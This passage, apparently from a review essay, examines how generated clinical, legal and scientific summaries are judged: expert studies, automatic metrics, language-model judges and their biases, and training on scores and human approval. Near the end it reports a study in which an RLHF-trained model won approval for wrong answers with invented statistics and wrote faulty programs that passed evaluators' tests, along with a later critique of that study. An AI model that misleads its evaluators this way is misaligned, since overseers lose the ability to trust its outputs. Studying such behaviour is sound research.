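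Mehri and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have trusted the generated summaries less because they recognized the style. It seems at least as likely that they trusted them less because information was missing. Twenty of the model's summaries scored 2 or less for completeness. Ten of these omitted information about what had happened during the stay, and nine omitted the management plan. Comparing trust in these 20 summaries with trust in the others would help show which explanation is right.

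The Groningen clinicians reported no made-up information in the model's summaries, but they had no records to check them against. In San Francisco, where reviewers had the notes, they found an average of 0.23 made-up statements per summary for the model and 0.31 for the doctors. At the model's rate, the Groningen summaries would contain about 67 made-up statements, though the real number could be much lower because the models and hospitals were different. Omissions were easier to notice in Groningen, since a reviewer could see in one summary what the other had left out.

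### Which omissions do harm

The San Francisco reviewers also rated how much harm each error could do on a scale from 0 to 7, where 4 meant potential for permanent harm. The 2024 preprint by Williams and colleagues gives the results for each type of error.

| Errors | Model | Doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions per summary | 1.75 | 0.86 |
| Inaccuracies per summary | 0.93 | 0.65 |
| Made-up statements per summary | 0.23 | 0.31 |
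| All errors per summary | 2.91 | 1.82 |
| Errors scoring 4 or more, in all 100 summaries | 6 | 5 |
| Omissions among those serious errors | 5 | 5 |

Omissions made up 55% of all errors but 10 of the 11 most serious ones. A factuality metric that checks only the statements in a summary would have missed those ten, so doctors have good reason to worry about coverage.

The model left out about twice as much as the doctors did, but made the same number of serious omissions. Most of its extra omissions were apparently minor, which may help explain why reviewers liked the two versions about equally. There were too few serious errors, though, to rule out a real difference in how often they occur.

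The reviewers still thought the model's summaries could do more harm overall, with an average harm score of 0.84 compared with 0.36 for the doctors'. Both scores are low, since 1 means potential for mild, temporary distress or discomfort. But a hospital that relied only on the preference votes would miss this difference.

The reviewers' jobs may also have affected how they judged the shorter text. The primary care and nursing facility doctors found the model's summaries more concise than those written by doctors, while the hospital doctors saw no clear difference. All three groups found the model's summaries less complete. Primary care and nursing facility doctors receive these summaries, so they benefit most from a quick read, but they may also have the most trouble finding out what is missing.

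### Accuracy and relevance in the emergency department

Emergency doctors often begin a note with one sentence about the patient's history and current problem. *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments* (Golchini, Mehandru and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-4o's versions of this sentence with the doctors' originals. Twenty-one emergency doctors judged sentences for 99 patients, with one reviewer per patient. They didn't know which sentence was GPT-4o's and could read up to seven notes from the patient's previous hospital stay.

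| | GPT-4o | Original doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 4.18 | 3.40 |
| Completeness | 3.69 | 3.25 |
| Clinical utility | 3.88 | 3.21 |
| Times preferred | 50 | 38 |

The reviewers had no preference in the other 11 cases. GPT-4o had a clear lead in all three ratings, but its 57% share of the choices could be due to chance. These results are compatible. Unlike a rating, a choice doesn't record how much better one sentence is, so a study needs more choices than ratings to detect the same difference.

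Reviewers explained their choices in 55 cases, and some rejected a sentence for a factual error. One chose GPT-4o's version because it didn't invent any medical history, adding that "accuracy matters even if incomplete". Another disliked a sentence that wrongly described a patient as being on oxygen. Either error could mislead a doctor from the start of the visit. In another case, both sentences listed a blood clot that the final scan had not confirmed, and the reviewer had no preference.

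Other reviewers chose a sentence because of one relevant fact. One chose the sentence that mentioned a history of drug-resistant bacteria in the urine, because the patient had abdominal pain. Another preferred the sentence that mentioned unstable vital signs, because it would have prompted them to see the patient sooner. A third chose GPT-4o's sentence because the doctor's sentence omitted a heart rhythm problem that might have caused the patient's fall.

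In these cases, reviewers valued a fact if it could change the diagnosis or how quickly they would act. The same heart condition might matter much less if the patient had come in with a cut finger. A coverage score that gave the condition a fixed weight would not reflect this difference. Golchini and colleagues don't report how often each reason occurred, so we can't tell whether accuracy or relevance decided more of the choices.

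The comparison probably favored GPT-4o. The original doctors had met the patients and could include what they had seen or heard, while the reviewers had only the earlier notes. Some of the "invented" history may therefore have been true. The researchers excluded 12 cases where the doctor's sentence gave a different main complaint from the one GPT-4o was given, but still describe their results as a likely upper limit on the model's advantage.

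### Metrics that favored the weaker notes

In an older study from another emergency department, doctors did not favor the notes that scored higher on metrics. Hartman, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*, trained a small Llama 2 model to write the notes that emergency staff give to hospital wards. Three emergency doctors reviewed the records of 50 patients, then rated the model's note and the doctor's original note for each patient.

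| | Model | Original doctor |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-2 | 0.322 | 0.088 |
| SCALE, a factuality metric based on entailment | 0.691 | 0.456 |
| Completeness, rated by doctors | 4.00 | 4.16 |
| Correctness, rated by doctors | 4.52 | 4.90 |
| Readability, rated by doctors | 4.00 | 4.64 |
| Usefulness, rated by doctors | 4.04 | 4.36 |

Both metrics scored the model's notes higher, but the doctors rated the original notes higher for every quality. The ROUGE comparison gave the model an advantage because the research team had edited the reference notes. The model was trained on 1,500 notes edited in the same way, so it probably picked up their wording and format. The original notes were more concise and used more medical shorthand, which lowered their scores. They also included knowledge that wasn't in the source notes, so SCALE could have counted some true statements as unsupported.

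The metrics here did not match the doctors' ratings. The doctors rated the same notes higher for completeness, correctness and usefulness.

The raters found few made-up statements in the model's notes, and none that seemed likely to do more than mild harm. They were more worried about missing information and faulty logic. They saw potential for the second most serious level of harm in 8.7% of their ratings for missing information and 7.3% of those for faulty logic, but gave the original notes no such ratings in either category. Faulty logic may be especially hard to catch with a program that checks statements separately, because each statement can be true even if the conclusion doesn't follow.

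All three raters were co-authors of the study and had helped edit the notes used for training. The paper doesn't mention hiding who had written each note. But bias toward their own system would have raised the model's ratings, so it can't explain why the original notes scored higher.

An even earlier study, *Clinical Text Summarization* (Van Veen, Van Uden and colleagues, 2023), seemed to find that doctors preferred generated summaries. Ten doctors, looking at the original text, compared GPT-4's summaries of radiology reports, patients' questions and hospital progress notes with human ones. They favored GPT-4's version in 36% of their answers and the human version in 19%, and saw no difference in 45%.

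However, these figures combine the doctors' answers to three separate questions, about which summary was more complete, which had less false information and which had less unimportant information. None of the questions was about overall preference. The study is therefore evidence that GPT-4 did well on coverage and factuality, but not that these qualities determine which summary a doctor would choose.

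Van Veen and colleagues also told readers to ignore places where a radiologist had referred to earlier scans or recommended further tests, since GPT-4 hadn't seen those scans and wasn't supposed to give recommendations. This made the comparison fairer to the model, but it excluded information another doctor might have wanted.

The study's correlations between metrics and doctors' answers were only about 0.2. The metrics measured how similar GPT-4's summary was to the human one, and the researchers compared this with how strongly doctors favored one of the two, regardless of which. Even a high correlation would have shown only that the metric could detect when the summaries differed, not that it could identify the better one.

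High similarity scores can also be misleading. In San Francisco, Williams and colleagues used numerical representations of the model's and doctors' summaries to compare their meaning. Similarity was high when both summaries described the same hospital stay, but also when the doctor's summary was about a different patient. Such a score may mostly reflect that both texts are discharge summaries.

### What headache specialists missed in correct answers

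The headache study by Lozano and colleagues gives more detail on why experts preferred human writing. Its reviewers preferred the human answer in 26 of 50 evaluations, but they were choosing among four answers, not comparing it directly with Sonnet's. Choosing at random, they would have picked each writer's answer about 12 or 13 times. The table lists the writers from most to least preferred.

| | Specialist | Sonnet | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 |
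|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 9.14 | 9.12 | 8.16 | 8.56 |
| Completeness | 8.86 | 8.40 | 8.26 | 7.86 |
| Usefulness | 8.14 | 7.34 | 6.60 | 6.12 |

Ranking the four authors by completeness gives the same order as the specialists' preferences, and ranking them by correctness reverses only the last two. The scores were therefore partly predictive, though a random ranking of four authors would match the preferences exactly one time in 24. As in several other studies, the same people gave the scores and chose their favorites.

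The specialists' comments suggest what the scores missed. Some valued clinical judgment that had no reference. One objected to drug doses that researchers had studied in trials but regulators had not approved. Such a dose can match the source and still be bad advice. Another wanted an approach to a problem but got a discussion of therapies, so even a complete list of treatments wouldn't have helped.

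A missing detail could also matter more than better writing. One reviewer correctly identified the human answer but thought GPT-4o's was perhaps more useful because it gave dosing ranges. Specialists may be more forgiving of errors they can correct at a glance. One human answer recommended "inhalation of 100%" without mentioning oxygen. A headache specialist would know what the author meant, but would be much more likely to miss a plausible, incorrect dose.

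We can't tell from these comments how much each factor influenced the choices. In most of them, reviewers were explaining why they thought a person had written an answer. Of those 50 explanations, 14 mentioned focus, 12 completeness, 12 the quality of the references and only 3 correctness. Correctness might still be essential to a doctor who uses an answer, even if it is a poor clue to who wrote it. The 23 optional comments mentioned focus and reference quality six times each, and synthesis of different studies three times.

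The specialists also had an advantage over the models, which received only the papers' abstracts. Reviewers said they valued details from the full text and disliked passages that stayed too close to the abstracts. Giving the models the full papers would show how much of the difference came from access to the full text.

### Legal errors that cost more than they score

Legal experts have raised a different problem with errors, the time it takes to correct them. For *Multi-LexSum* (2022), researchers worked with the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, which publishes summaries of civil rights lawsuits, and used BART, an older model, to draft summaries from court documents. BART often made up key facts such as the filing date or the court's name, and the Clearinghouse's experts said correcting a draft would take longer than writing a new summary.

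If a summary makes 40 claims and gets the court and the filing date wrong, its factuality score is 0.95. But an editor who finds those two errors can no longer assume that the other names and dates are right, and has to check them all. The score doesn't measure this extra checking, which depends on how many claims could be wrong, not just on how many are.

The experts helped redesign the system, but the writers who used it still rated its drafts poorly. Two writers, law students trained to contribute to the project, spent 180 hours editing drafts for 40 new cases, or four and a half hours on each. This tests usefulness more directly than comparing finished summaries does, because it includes the work of making a draft publishable. Current models make fewer mistakes in drafts like these, so the result may now be different, but an editor would still need to know which facts to check.

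Legal experts' ratings have also differed from metric scores. In *Legal Case Document Summarization* (2022), a senior law professor and two recent law graduates rated seven programs' summaries of five Indian court cases. Programs trained on example summaries scored higher on ROUGE, but the experts' ratings didn't show the same advantage. With only five cases, this is weak evidence about which programs are better, but it is a reason not to choose one by ROUGE alone.

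*Summarisation of German Judgments in conjunction with a Class-based Evaluation* (2025) points out that ROUGE doesn't measure correctness or language quality. Legal experts in the study judged these separately, using summaries of 100 judgments and the original guiding principles, which state a decision's main legal points.

Coverage scores correlate somewhat with lawyers' ratings. *Comparison of Unsupervised Metrics for Evaluating Judicial Decision Extraction* (2025) tested programs that extract the main parts of court decisions. A coverage metric had a correlation of 0.51 with experts' ratings, which accounts for about 26% of the variation in them. A measure based on how often terms appeared did slightly better, at 0.54. But the experts rated extracted passages rather than choosing between summaries, so these results are only weak evidence of which summary a lawyer would prefer.

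### Science's press office

Science writers have another reason to reject small errors, because reporters may repeat them. The press team for *Science* and its sister journals writes short summaries of new papers for journalists. Starting in December 2023, it spent about a year testing whether ChatGPT Plus could do the same. Grammar Girl's *What a ‘Science’ magazine experiment says about the future of AI* reports that ChatGPT summarized about 64 papers the team had already covered, using three prompts for each. The writers then compared the results with their own summaries.

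The writers scored ChatGPT's summaries from 1 to 5. Briefly's *Science journalists find ChatGPT is bad at summarizing scientific papers* gives averages of 2.26 for whether a summary would fit in with the team's work and 2.14 for whether it was compelling. One summary got the top score and 30 got the lowest. CASW's *Can ChatGPT Help Science Writers?* quotes the team's conclusion that ChatGPT Plus "did not meet SciPak's standards". SciPak is the team's press package.

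The writers knew which summaries were theirs and had an interest in the result. Abigail Eisenstadt, who led the test, explained this design in an interview for The Last Word on Nothing's *Why Science's press team won't be using AI to write releases*. She said that someone who hasn't read a paper won't notice that a summary leaves out the sample size or the fact that the study was in mice. It helps to have judges who have read the paper, but other writers could have done that and then compared the summaries without knowing who had written them.

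A small change in wording can make a summary unusable. ChatGPT suggested the headline "Childhood obesity increases schizophrenia risk, new study finds" for a paper that had found an association between higher body mass index in childhood and schizophrenia, but not that one caused the other. The headline covers the paper's main topic and gets the direction of the association right, so it could score well on coverage and pass a careless factuality check. Eisenstadt said she would have been ashamed to share the summary even with a family member.

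She also said that an editor would have to read the whole study, including the methods, to be sure of catching the mistake. As with the invented court dates, checking the draft could take more work than it saved. ChatGPT also kept calling studies "groundbreaking", which the writers considered inaccurate, so they eventually changed the prompt to forbid the word. A repeated error like this is annoying but easy to fix, because an editor knows what to look for.

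The omissions that bothered the writers were harder to fix. Eisenstadt said that ChatGPT could "transcribe" a paper by restating its contents, but couldn't "translate" it by explaining what the findings meant and how they fit into earlier research. It did better with review articles, which already include some of that explanation. When the team asked for one summary of two related papers, ChatGPT focused on only one.

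A coverage score based on a single paper might not detect this weakness, because some of the context the writers wanted came from their knowledge of the field and wouldn't appear in a list of facts from the paper.

The test is weak evidence of what current models can do, because it ended around the time the first reasoning models came out and the team used simple prompts without any examples of its own summaries. Average scores between 2 and 3 also didn't mean every draft was hopeless. Eisenstadt said she wouldn't dismiss the summaries outright, but she wouldn't bother with the editing they needed.

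## Language models as judges of summaries

The writers at *Science* rejected summaries that didn't explain what a finding meant. ROUGE can't measure whether a summary explains this, but a researcher can ask a language model to judge it. A language-model judge also needs no reference summary, and the same model can rate clarity, accuracy or usefulness with different instructions.

To get a rating, researchers usually give the model a summary, a property to judge and a scale. One prompt from Cachola and colleagues describes a reader's role, field and question. The model writes detailed feedback, then rates how informative the summary would be for that reader, from 1 (no useful information) to 5 (highly informative). Researchers can instead ask the model to choose between two texts. Hou and colleagues told four models to act as experts in scientific literature and answer only "A" or "B", considering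 relevance, accuracy, clarity and the use of citations.

Because the prompt can describe the reader, a judge could in principle choose Summary B of the knee trial for the busy family doctor and Summary A for the guideline writer. ROUGE scores would be the same for both readers. Early results were encouraging. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites research in which strong judges matched people's preferences more than 80% of the time on general chat, and GPT-4 agreed with Hsu and colleagues' medical experts about as well as they agreed with one another. But asking a judge to rate usefulness doesn't guarantee that the rating measures it.

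### Small changes with a known effect

Cachola and colleagues tested whether metric scores change sensibly when a summary changes. They took 50 papers from each of four collections and altered the reference summaries in five ways. They scored every version with older metrics and with two judges, Llama-3.3-70B and Prometheus-7B, a small model trained to evaluate text. Llama also made the last three types of alteration.

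| Change to the summary | What the score should do | Main failures |
|---|---|---|
| Add up to five sentences from unrelated papers | Fall | Both judges' informativeness ratings rose |
| Rebuild the summary one sentence at a time | Rise | ROUGE fell, and Prometheus's ratings showed no clear trend |
| Lengthen it without adding information | Stay the same | ROUGE and BERTScore fell, and most of the judges' ratings changed |
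| Shorten it without losing information | Stay the same | The same |
| Rewrite it for a different audience | Fall | Several of Prometheus's ratings rose |

The test with unrelated sentences gives the clearest result. The judges' informativeness ratings tended to rise with the number of unrelated sentences in a summary, with a correlation of 0.85 for Llama and 0.75 for Prometheus. No doctor would find Summary A of the knee trial more informative with five added sentences about coral reefs, but the judges may have treated more text as more information. Llama's coherence ratings tended to fall (a correlation of −0.58), so the result depends on which property the judge is asked to rate.

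In the next two rewriting tests, both judges rated coherence, fluency, informativeness and overall quality higher after Llama had lengthened the summaries, and also after it had shortened them. Cachola and colleagues conclude that most of the judges' ratings depend strongly on length, but a preference for longer text can't explain both results. The judges may have liked Llama's prose better than the original.

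Some of these changes were also small. The researchers seem to have tested one longer and one shorter version, and a correlation computed from only two points is always 1 or −1 unless the scores are equal. Llama's ratings of coherence and overall quality passed the shortening test on a second measure, which ignored changes below 5%.

The audience test is harder to interpret. Versions for undergraduates, journalists and domain experts counted as increasing levels of change, although the expert version of a scientific abstract might be the closest to the original. A higher fluency rating could also be correct if the new version reads better.

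One of the ROUGE results looks wrong. If the complete original is the reference, every sentence the researchers restored should raise recall while precision stays at 100%, so the F1 score can only rise. It fell instead, with a correlation of −0.63. This might be because of how the researchers averaged summaries of different lengths. Either way, the test isn't good evidence that judges notice missing content better than ROUGE does.

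### Readers with real questions

For the second part of their study, Cachola and colleagues recruited 20 volunteers, including researchers, nurses and undergraduates. Each volunteer described their role, expertise and needs, then typed a question from their own work. A program found ten relevant abstracts, and Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3.1 each wrote two summaries of them, one with the volunteer's profile and one without. The volunteer compared the summaries in two pairs, then compared the two winners, and could answer "neither" if no summary met their needs. The volunteers completed 140 of these sessions, for a total of 420 comparisons.

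Unlike most judges in the earlier studies, these readers wanted the answers for themselves. They chose DeepSeek's summary in 73% of first-round comparisons with Llama's. When DeepSeek had written both summaries, the researchers estimated from a model that readers would choose the one based on their profile about 65% of the time (95% confidence interval: 50% to 77%). Writing for a particular reader therefore seems to have helped.

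Metrics hardly predicted these choices. The table shows agreement with readers as Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance.

| Scores from | Lowest agreement | Highest agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional metrics | −0.029 (BERTScore) | 0.173 (SummaQA, based on question answering) |
| Prometheus-7B | −0.150 (Persona Precision and Persona Recall) | 0.158 (coherence) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.179 (informativeness) | 0.053 (FActScore) |

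If readers had only two equally popular options, an alpha of 0.173 would mean agreeing with them about 59% of the time.

Persona Recall, the reader-specific coverage score, did no better, and the same was true of Persona Precision, which measures how many of a summary's statements are relevant to the reader. The unrelated sentences in the first test should have lowered the Persona Precision score, but it did not fall overall with either judge. Cachola and colleagues point out that both metrics rely on a model's prediction of what the reader needs and give every need the same weight. Both metrics also leave out what the reader already knows.

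These results are weaker evidence against judges than they appear, because of how the researchers counted ties. Readers answered "neither" in about 9% of comparisons. For the judges, the researchers recorded "neither" whenever two ratings on the 1-to-5 scale were equal. A judge that gave both summaries a 4 therefore counted as disagreeing with every reader who picked one.

Tied ratings could lower alpha substantially. Suppose a judge rates both summaries equally in half of the pairs and matches the reader's choice in 65% of the rest. Its alpha would be only about 0.01. If it chose at random in the rest, its alpha would be about −0.09, close to the average of −0.087 for Llama's scores. The negative values may therefore mean that the ratings were too coarse to separate similar summaries, not that the judge preferred summaries that readers disliked.

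The study has other limitations. It had no reference summaries, so the researchers used the titles of the ten papers instead, and ROUGE measured how many words a summary shared with that list of titles. Only two models wrote summaries, and readers clearly preferred one of them, so a metric's result depends heavily on whether it favored DeepSeek. Llama also judged its own summaries against DeepSeek's.

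Both judges are much weaker than the best models of late 2026, and they rated summaries one at a time, while readers compared them side by side. The agreement results also leave out the prompt closest to the readers' instructions. Because the data are public, other researchers could ask a stronger model to choose between the same pairs.

### How the choice of judge changes the winner

Stronger judges can still disagree. While developing systems for TREC's 2026 track, Zendel and colleagues compared one of their systems with the organizers' baseline on 20 topics, changing only the judge between comparisons. The three judges were from the same model family, but the system's win rate was 17.5% with GPT-5.6 Sol, 25.0% with GPT-5.6 Terra and 45.0% with GPT-5.6 Luna. The researchers note that the judges weren't equally independent of the systems they compared, so some may have favored text from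 a closely related model.

The order of the reports also affected the judge's choices. Against another of the team's systems, sol-research-first won 37.7% of the decided comparisons when its report came first and 76.7% when it came second. It won about 57% overall, so position made more difference than the gap between the systems. Showing each pair in both orders and combining the results removes most of this bias from the average, but a judge that reverses its choice when the order is swapped hasn't identified a better report.

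Before the official evaluation, Zendel and colleagues also had Luna compare six of their systems with the baseline on all 119 topics. The last column gives the official coverage scores for the 17 topics in Batch 1.

| System | Average words | Win rate with Luna as judge | Vital items covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| sol-research-first | 937 | 91.2% | 0.892 |
| sol-default | 883 | 90.3% | 0.790 |
| brief-hybrid | 834 | 84.9% | 0.892 |
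| brief-base | 830 | 83.6% | 0.824 |
| facets | 613 | 11.3% | 0.831 |
| facetrag | 389 | 0.0% | 0.600 |

Luna's win rates put the systems in the same order as the length of their reports, longest first. The facets system covered more vital items than sol-default, but it lost 105 of its 119 comparisons, while sol-default won 107. Length may not be the cause, because the two systems with the shortest reports also used weaker models. But in Batch 1, TREC's human assessors preferred the shorter reports of owa-glm5, which the team finished too late to include in this test, to those of sol-research-first. A developer who trusted Luna might therefore have chosen the wrong system to improve. Separate checks found weak citations that the judges' choices hadn't revealed.

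Hou and colleagues measured such preferences more directly by giving four open models pairs of answers that researchers had already judged in *SciArena*. Two of the judges, Gemma and Qwen, strongly favored longer answers, while researchers showed no clear preference for length. This bias isn't inevitable, since Skywork-Critic, a model trained specifically to judge text, didn't favor length. Telling the judges not to be swayed by length changed at most 3% of their decisions.

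All four judges also gave more weight than researchers did to content that appeared in only one answer and to the variety of sources. A one-standard-deviation lead in source variety raised an answer's chance of winning by 5.2 to 7.5 percentage points with the judges, compared with 1.8 points with researchers. The judges couldn't open the cited papers, so they rewarded variety without checking whether the sources supported the answer.

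Judges may also favor text from their own model. *LLMs as Narcissistic Evaluators* (Liu, Moosavi and Lin, 2023) found that older model-based metrics gave higher scores to summaries from the models they were built on, especially when they had no reference summary. This doesn't always happen. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) compared how judges from the same family and from other families treated identical answers. It attributes the remaining difference in how often they reported errors to the answers themselves and to faulty labels. Reviewers checked 25 apparent false alarms and found that none was actually false.

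### How well judges match experts

Zhao and colleagues ran the largest test against experts' choices. They took 2,000 votes from *SciArena* in which a researcher had preferred one of two answers, and tested whether language models would pick the same one.

| Judge | Matched the researcher's choice |
|---|---|
| o3 | 65.1% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 63.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 61.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59.2% |
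| Llama 4 Maverick | 57.5% |

Researchers agreed with one another's votes 82% of the time, so even o3 achieved less than half of the possible improvement over guessing. The two figures come from different samples, and the judges' test left out ties, but these differences can't easily explain such a large gap. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better, though GPT-5 didn't improve on the older o3.

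Judges look much better where experts disagree with each other. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), experts compared research reports written by AI systems. GPT-5.5 agreed with an individual expert's choice 68% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 58% of the time. But the test used just ten pairs of reports, and the confidence interval for the judge's 68% runs from 54% to 80%. A judge can also agree with experts more often than they agree with each other without understanding the subject better, because its choices vary less from one pair to the next.

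*EuroExec* (2026) used DeepSeek v4-Pro as a judge and found that it correlated with human evaluators better than they did with one another. But it overrated the best models and underrated the worst, so its scores exaggerated the differences between models. A developer could trust such a judge to identify a bad model and still be misled about whether a small lead matters.

Expert-written rubrics might help by replacing one broad judgment with many narrow ones. In *LexRubric* (2026), the judge Qwen3.6-27B agreed with three legal experts on 79% of rubric items, with an average kappa of 0.59. On HealthBench, which tests health advice, one judge in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) was right about 70% of the time, whether it assessed the criteria separately or all at once. Both papers tested how well judges decide whether an answer meets a criterion, which is closer to scoring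 coverage than to predicting which answer an expert would choose.

In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of judgment on the same legal work. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write documents for 30 tasks at three intended levels of quality. Fifty-one practicing lawyers either scored the documents with detailed rubrics written by legal experts or chose the better of two documents. GPT-5.4 and its smaller version did the same. The table gives the average Spearman correlation between rankings of the three levels.

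| Rankings compared | Rubric scores | Choices between pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers and the intended order | 0.150 | 0.908 |
| GPT-5.4 and lawyers | 0.200 | 0.375 |
| GPT-5.4-mini and lawyers | 0.242 | 0.611 |

The lawyers' rubric scores barely recovered the intended order, while their choices between documents recovered it well and took less than half as long. A rubric total is much like a coverage score, so it may miss qualities that lawyers recognize only when they compare two documents. The rubrics may also have poorly matched the differences between these documents, since about three quarters of the comparisons on individual criteria were ties.

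Both models matched the lawyers better when they compared documents in pairs, but GPT-5.4's correlation of 0.375 is modest. With three levels to rank, swapping two adjacent levels lowers a task's correlation from 1 to 0.5, so the smaller model's apparent advantage may mean little. When Yang and colleagues reversed which document in a pair was longer, they estimated that length accounted for about 66% of the lawyers' preference for the better document. A judge that favored long documents could therefore match many of the lawyers' choices without recognizing good legal analysis.

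Better instructions can also make judges agree with one another without bringing them much closer to experts. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) had a model rewrite the parts of a rubric that five judges disagreed about most. The judges then agreed more on the *SummEval* news summaries, but their agreement with expert ratings hardly changed (τ changed by −0.007). In *LH-Bench* (2026), replacing model-written rubrics with expert-written ones raised agreement among judges from a kappa of 0.46 to 0.60, but their agreement with experts' pairwise choices rose only from 46.5% to 52.0%. Judges that agree may therefore be making the same mistake.

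High agreement with people can also hide a serious failure, especially in judging factuality. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) describes a judge that matched the researchers' labels for 102 of 105 descriptions by calling every one faithful, so it missed all three that were inaccurate. Many studies don't check agreement with people at all. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (2026) found that only 14 of 61 papers on uncertainty in generated text had validated their automated judges against people.

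Language model judges do somewhat better at ranking whole systems, as we would expect when scores are averaged. In *Auto-Judge*, Farzi, Hagen and colleagues (2026) had two older models, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, score reports from three 2025 TREC tracks, then compared the resulting system rankings with the official ones.

| TREC 2025 track | τ with Llama as judge | τ with Qwen as judge | τ with a simple formula |
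|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval-Augmented Generation, vital nuggets | 0.486 | 0.507 | 0.264 |
| DRAGUN, reports that help readers assess a news story | 0.395 | 0.432 | 0.531 |
| RAGTIME, nugget coverage | 0.691 | 0.673 | 0.382 |

On DRAGUN, the formula, which combined keyword matching, length and similar features, beat both language models. The judges did best on RAGTIME, but another Llama model had produced the official scores there, so part of the agreement may come from similar models making similar judgments. On all three tracks, agreement was weaker when Farzi and colleagues gave more weight to the top systems, which are usually the ones a developer needs to tell apart.

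TREC Auto-Judge is running a similar test of newer judges. Submissions for 2026 closed on October 14, and the organizers plan to compare them with manual assessments that become available after the TREC conference. Where assessors have also compared reports side by side, checking against those choices would show whether the judges can predict preference in addition to coverage.

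## Using scores and preferences to choose, train and report on models

A developer can use a score or a set of preferences to choose between finished models or to train a new one. Training tests the measure more severely, because the model learns whatever the measure rewards, whether or not it improves the summaries. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people make it their target.

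### Training on scores

Stiennon and colleagues tested this with ROUGE in 2020 by having a model write several summaries of each post and keeping the one with the highest score. As the number of summaries to choose from grew, people's preference for the ones ROUGE picked peaked early and at a low level. When the researchers instead chose with a model trained to predict people's choices, preference peaked later and much higher.

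ROUGE also became less useful as the summaries improved. It agreed with judges on about 57% of pairs from models trained on human-written summaries. For models trained on people's preferences, it agreed on only about 50%, which is no better than guessing.

More recently, Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson trained models on factuality metrics (*Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, 2026). They had each model write two similar summaries of a document, then scored each one with SummaC and with a metric based on similarity to the source. If the two metrics favored the same summary, they trained the model to make that summary more likely. Otherwise, they discarded the pair.

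They then measured factuality with AlignScore, which they hadn't used in training. For 500 documents from each collection, they also asked GPT-4o-mini to compare the new summaries with those from a baseline version of the summarization model.

| Model | News: change in AlignScore | News: win rate against baseline | Reddit: change in AlignScore | Reddit: win rate against baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
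| BART | +24.7 | 51.4% | +9.3 | 47.2% |
| GPT-J | +16.1 | 44.2% | +4.2 | 46.8% |
| LLaMA | +2.6 | 42.0% | +2.1 | 43.4% |
| DeepSeek | +0.7 | 39.0% | +1.8 | 40.8% |

AlignScore rose in all eight comparisons, but the judge preferred the baseline in seven of them, and five of those results are too lopsided to be chance. On Reddit posts, the judge also preferred summaries from models trained on human feedback, choosing the factuality-trained ones only 39% to 43% of the time. For BART, the judge preferred the feedback-trained model even though its AlignScore was 73.1, compared with 94.2 for the factuality-trained model.

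GPT-4o-mini's stated reasons suggest that it chose summaries for their detail. Ye and colleagues found that their own summaries were more abstract and left out details that might have been wrong. The factuality formula encourages such omissions, because only claims that appear in a summary can count as unsupported.

The judge may still have given some credit for accuracy. In both collections, the models whose AlignScore rose most also had the highest win rates. DeepSeek's summaries already scored well, so its training may have removed detail without improving factuality enough to make up for it.

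The judge was a small language model. Such judges often favor detail more than people do, so experts might have chosen differently. Some of the improvement in factuality scores may also not reflect more factual summaries. AlignScore and SummaC both rely on entailment, and Ramprasad and Wallace raised both scores just by adding a meaningless phrase.

### Training on people's approval

To train on preferences, Stiennon and colleagues first built a reward model, which predicts how much people will like a summary. They then trained the summarizer to maximize

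r − c × log(P_new / P_old),

where r is the reward model's prediction, and P_new and P_old are the probabilities that the new and original summarizers would write that summary. The second term penalizes the new summarizer for moving away from the original, and c sets the size of the penalty.

People liked the summaries more after moderate training. A small model trained this way beat the human-written references 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size trained only on human-written summaries. But as the researchers weakened the penalty and the summarizer moved further from the original model, people began to like its summaries less. Eventually the reward model's predictions correlated negatively with people's choices.

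The reward model also tended to give higher scores to longer summaries. When people improved a summary by making it shorter, other people preferred the edited version 76% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 63% of the time. Length explains only a small part of the summarizer's success, though, since adjusting for it lowered the best model's win rate against the references from about 70% to 65%.

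These failures are fairly easy to notice because people dislike the summaries. A model that wins approval for wrong answers would be worse. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested for this using questions about long stories and programming problems. RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, means training on people's judgments. For each story question, the model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer, with the story available, or ten minutes to judge a program.

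| Training signal | Change in approval (percentage points) | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions, judgments on similar answers | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions, votes from a public arena | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. The trained model supported wrong answers with invented statistics and more consistent arguments, and wrote faulty programs that passed the evaluators' own tests.

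A later examination of the code undermines much of this evidence. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) found that the training program had cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The reward model received no story at all, so it could only reward arguments that sounded right.

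Chandna and colleagues repeated the arena version with complete stories and a newer model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward no longer increased as correct answers declined. When they cut the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance without falling as the reward rose. The missing text explains the lack of learning better than the original drop in accuracy. They tested only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the human evaluation, so we don't know whether people would still have accepted more wrong answers.

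The original experiment is weak evidence about ordinary training. But it is a good reason to be cautious about preferences from people who choose without seeing the source, because a reward model trained on those choices also has little chance to learn which summaries are accurate.

### Weighted sums and minimum standards

A developer who has several ratings for each summary needs a rule for combining them. The usual choice is a weighted sum, such as

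total = w₁ × factuality + w₂ × coverage + w₃ × clarity,

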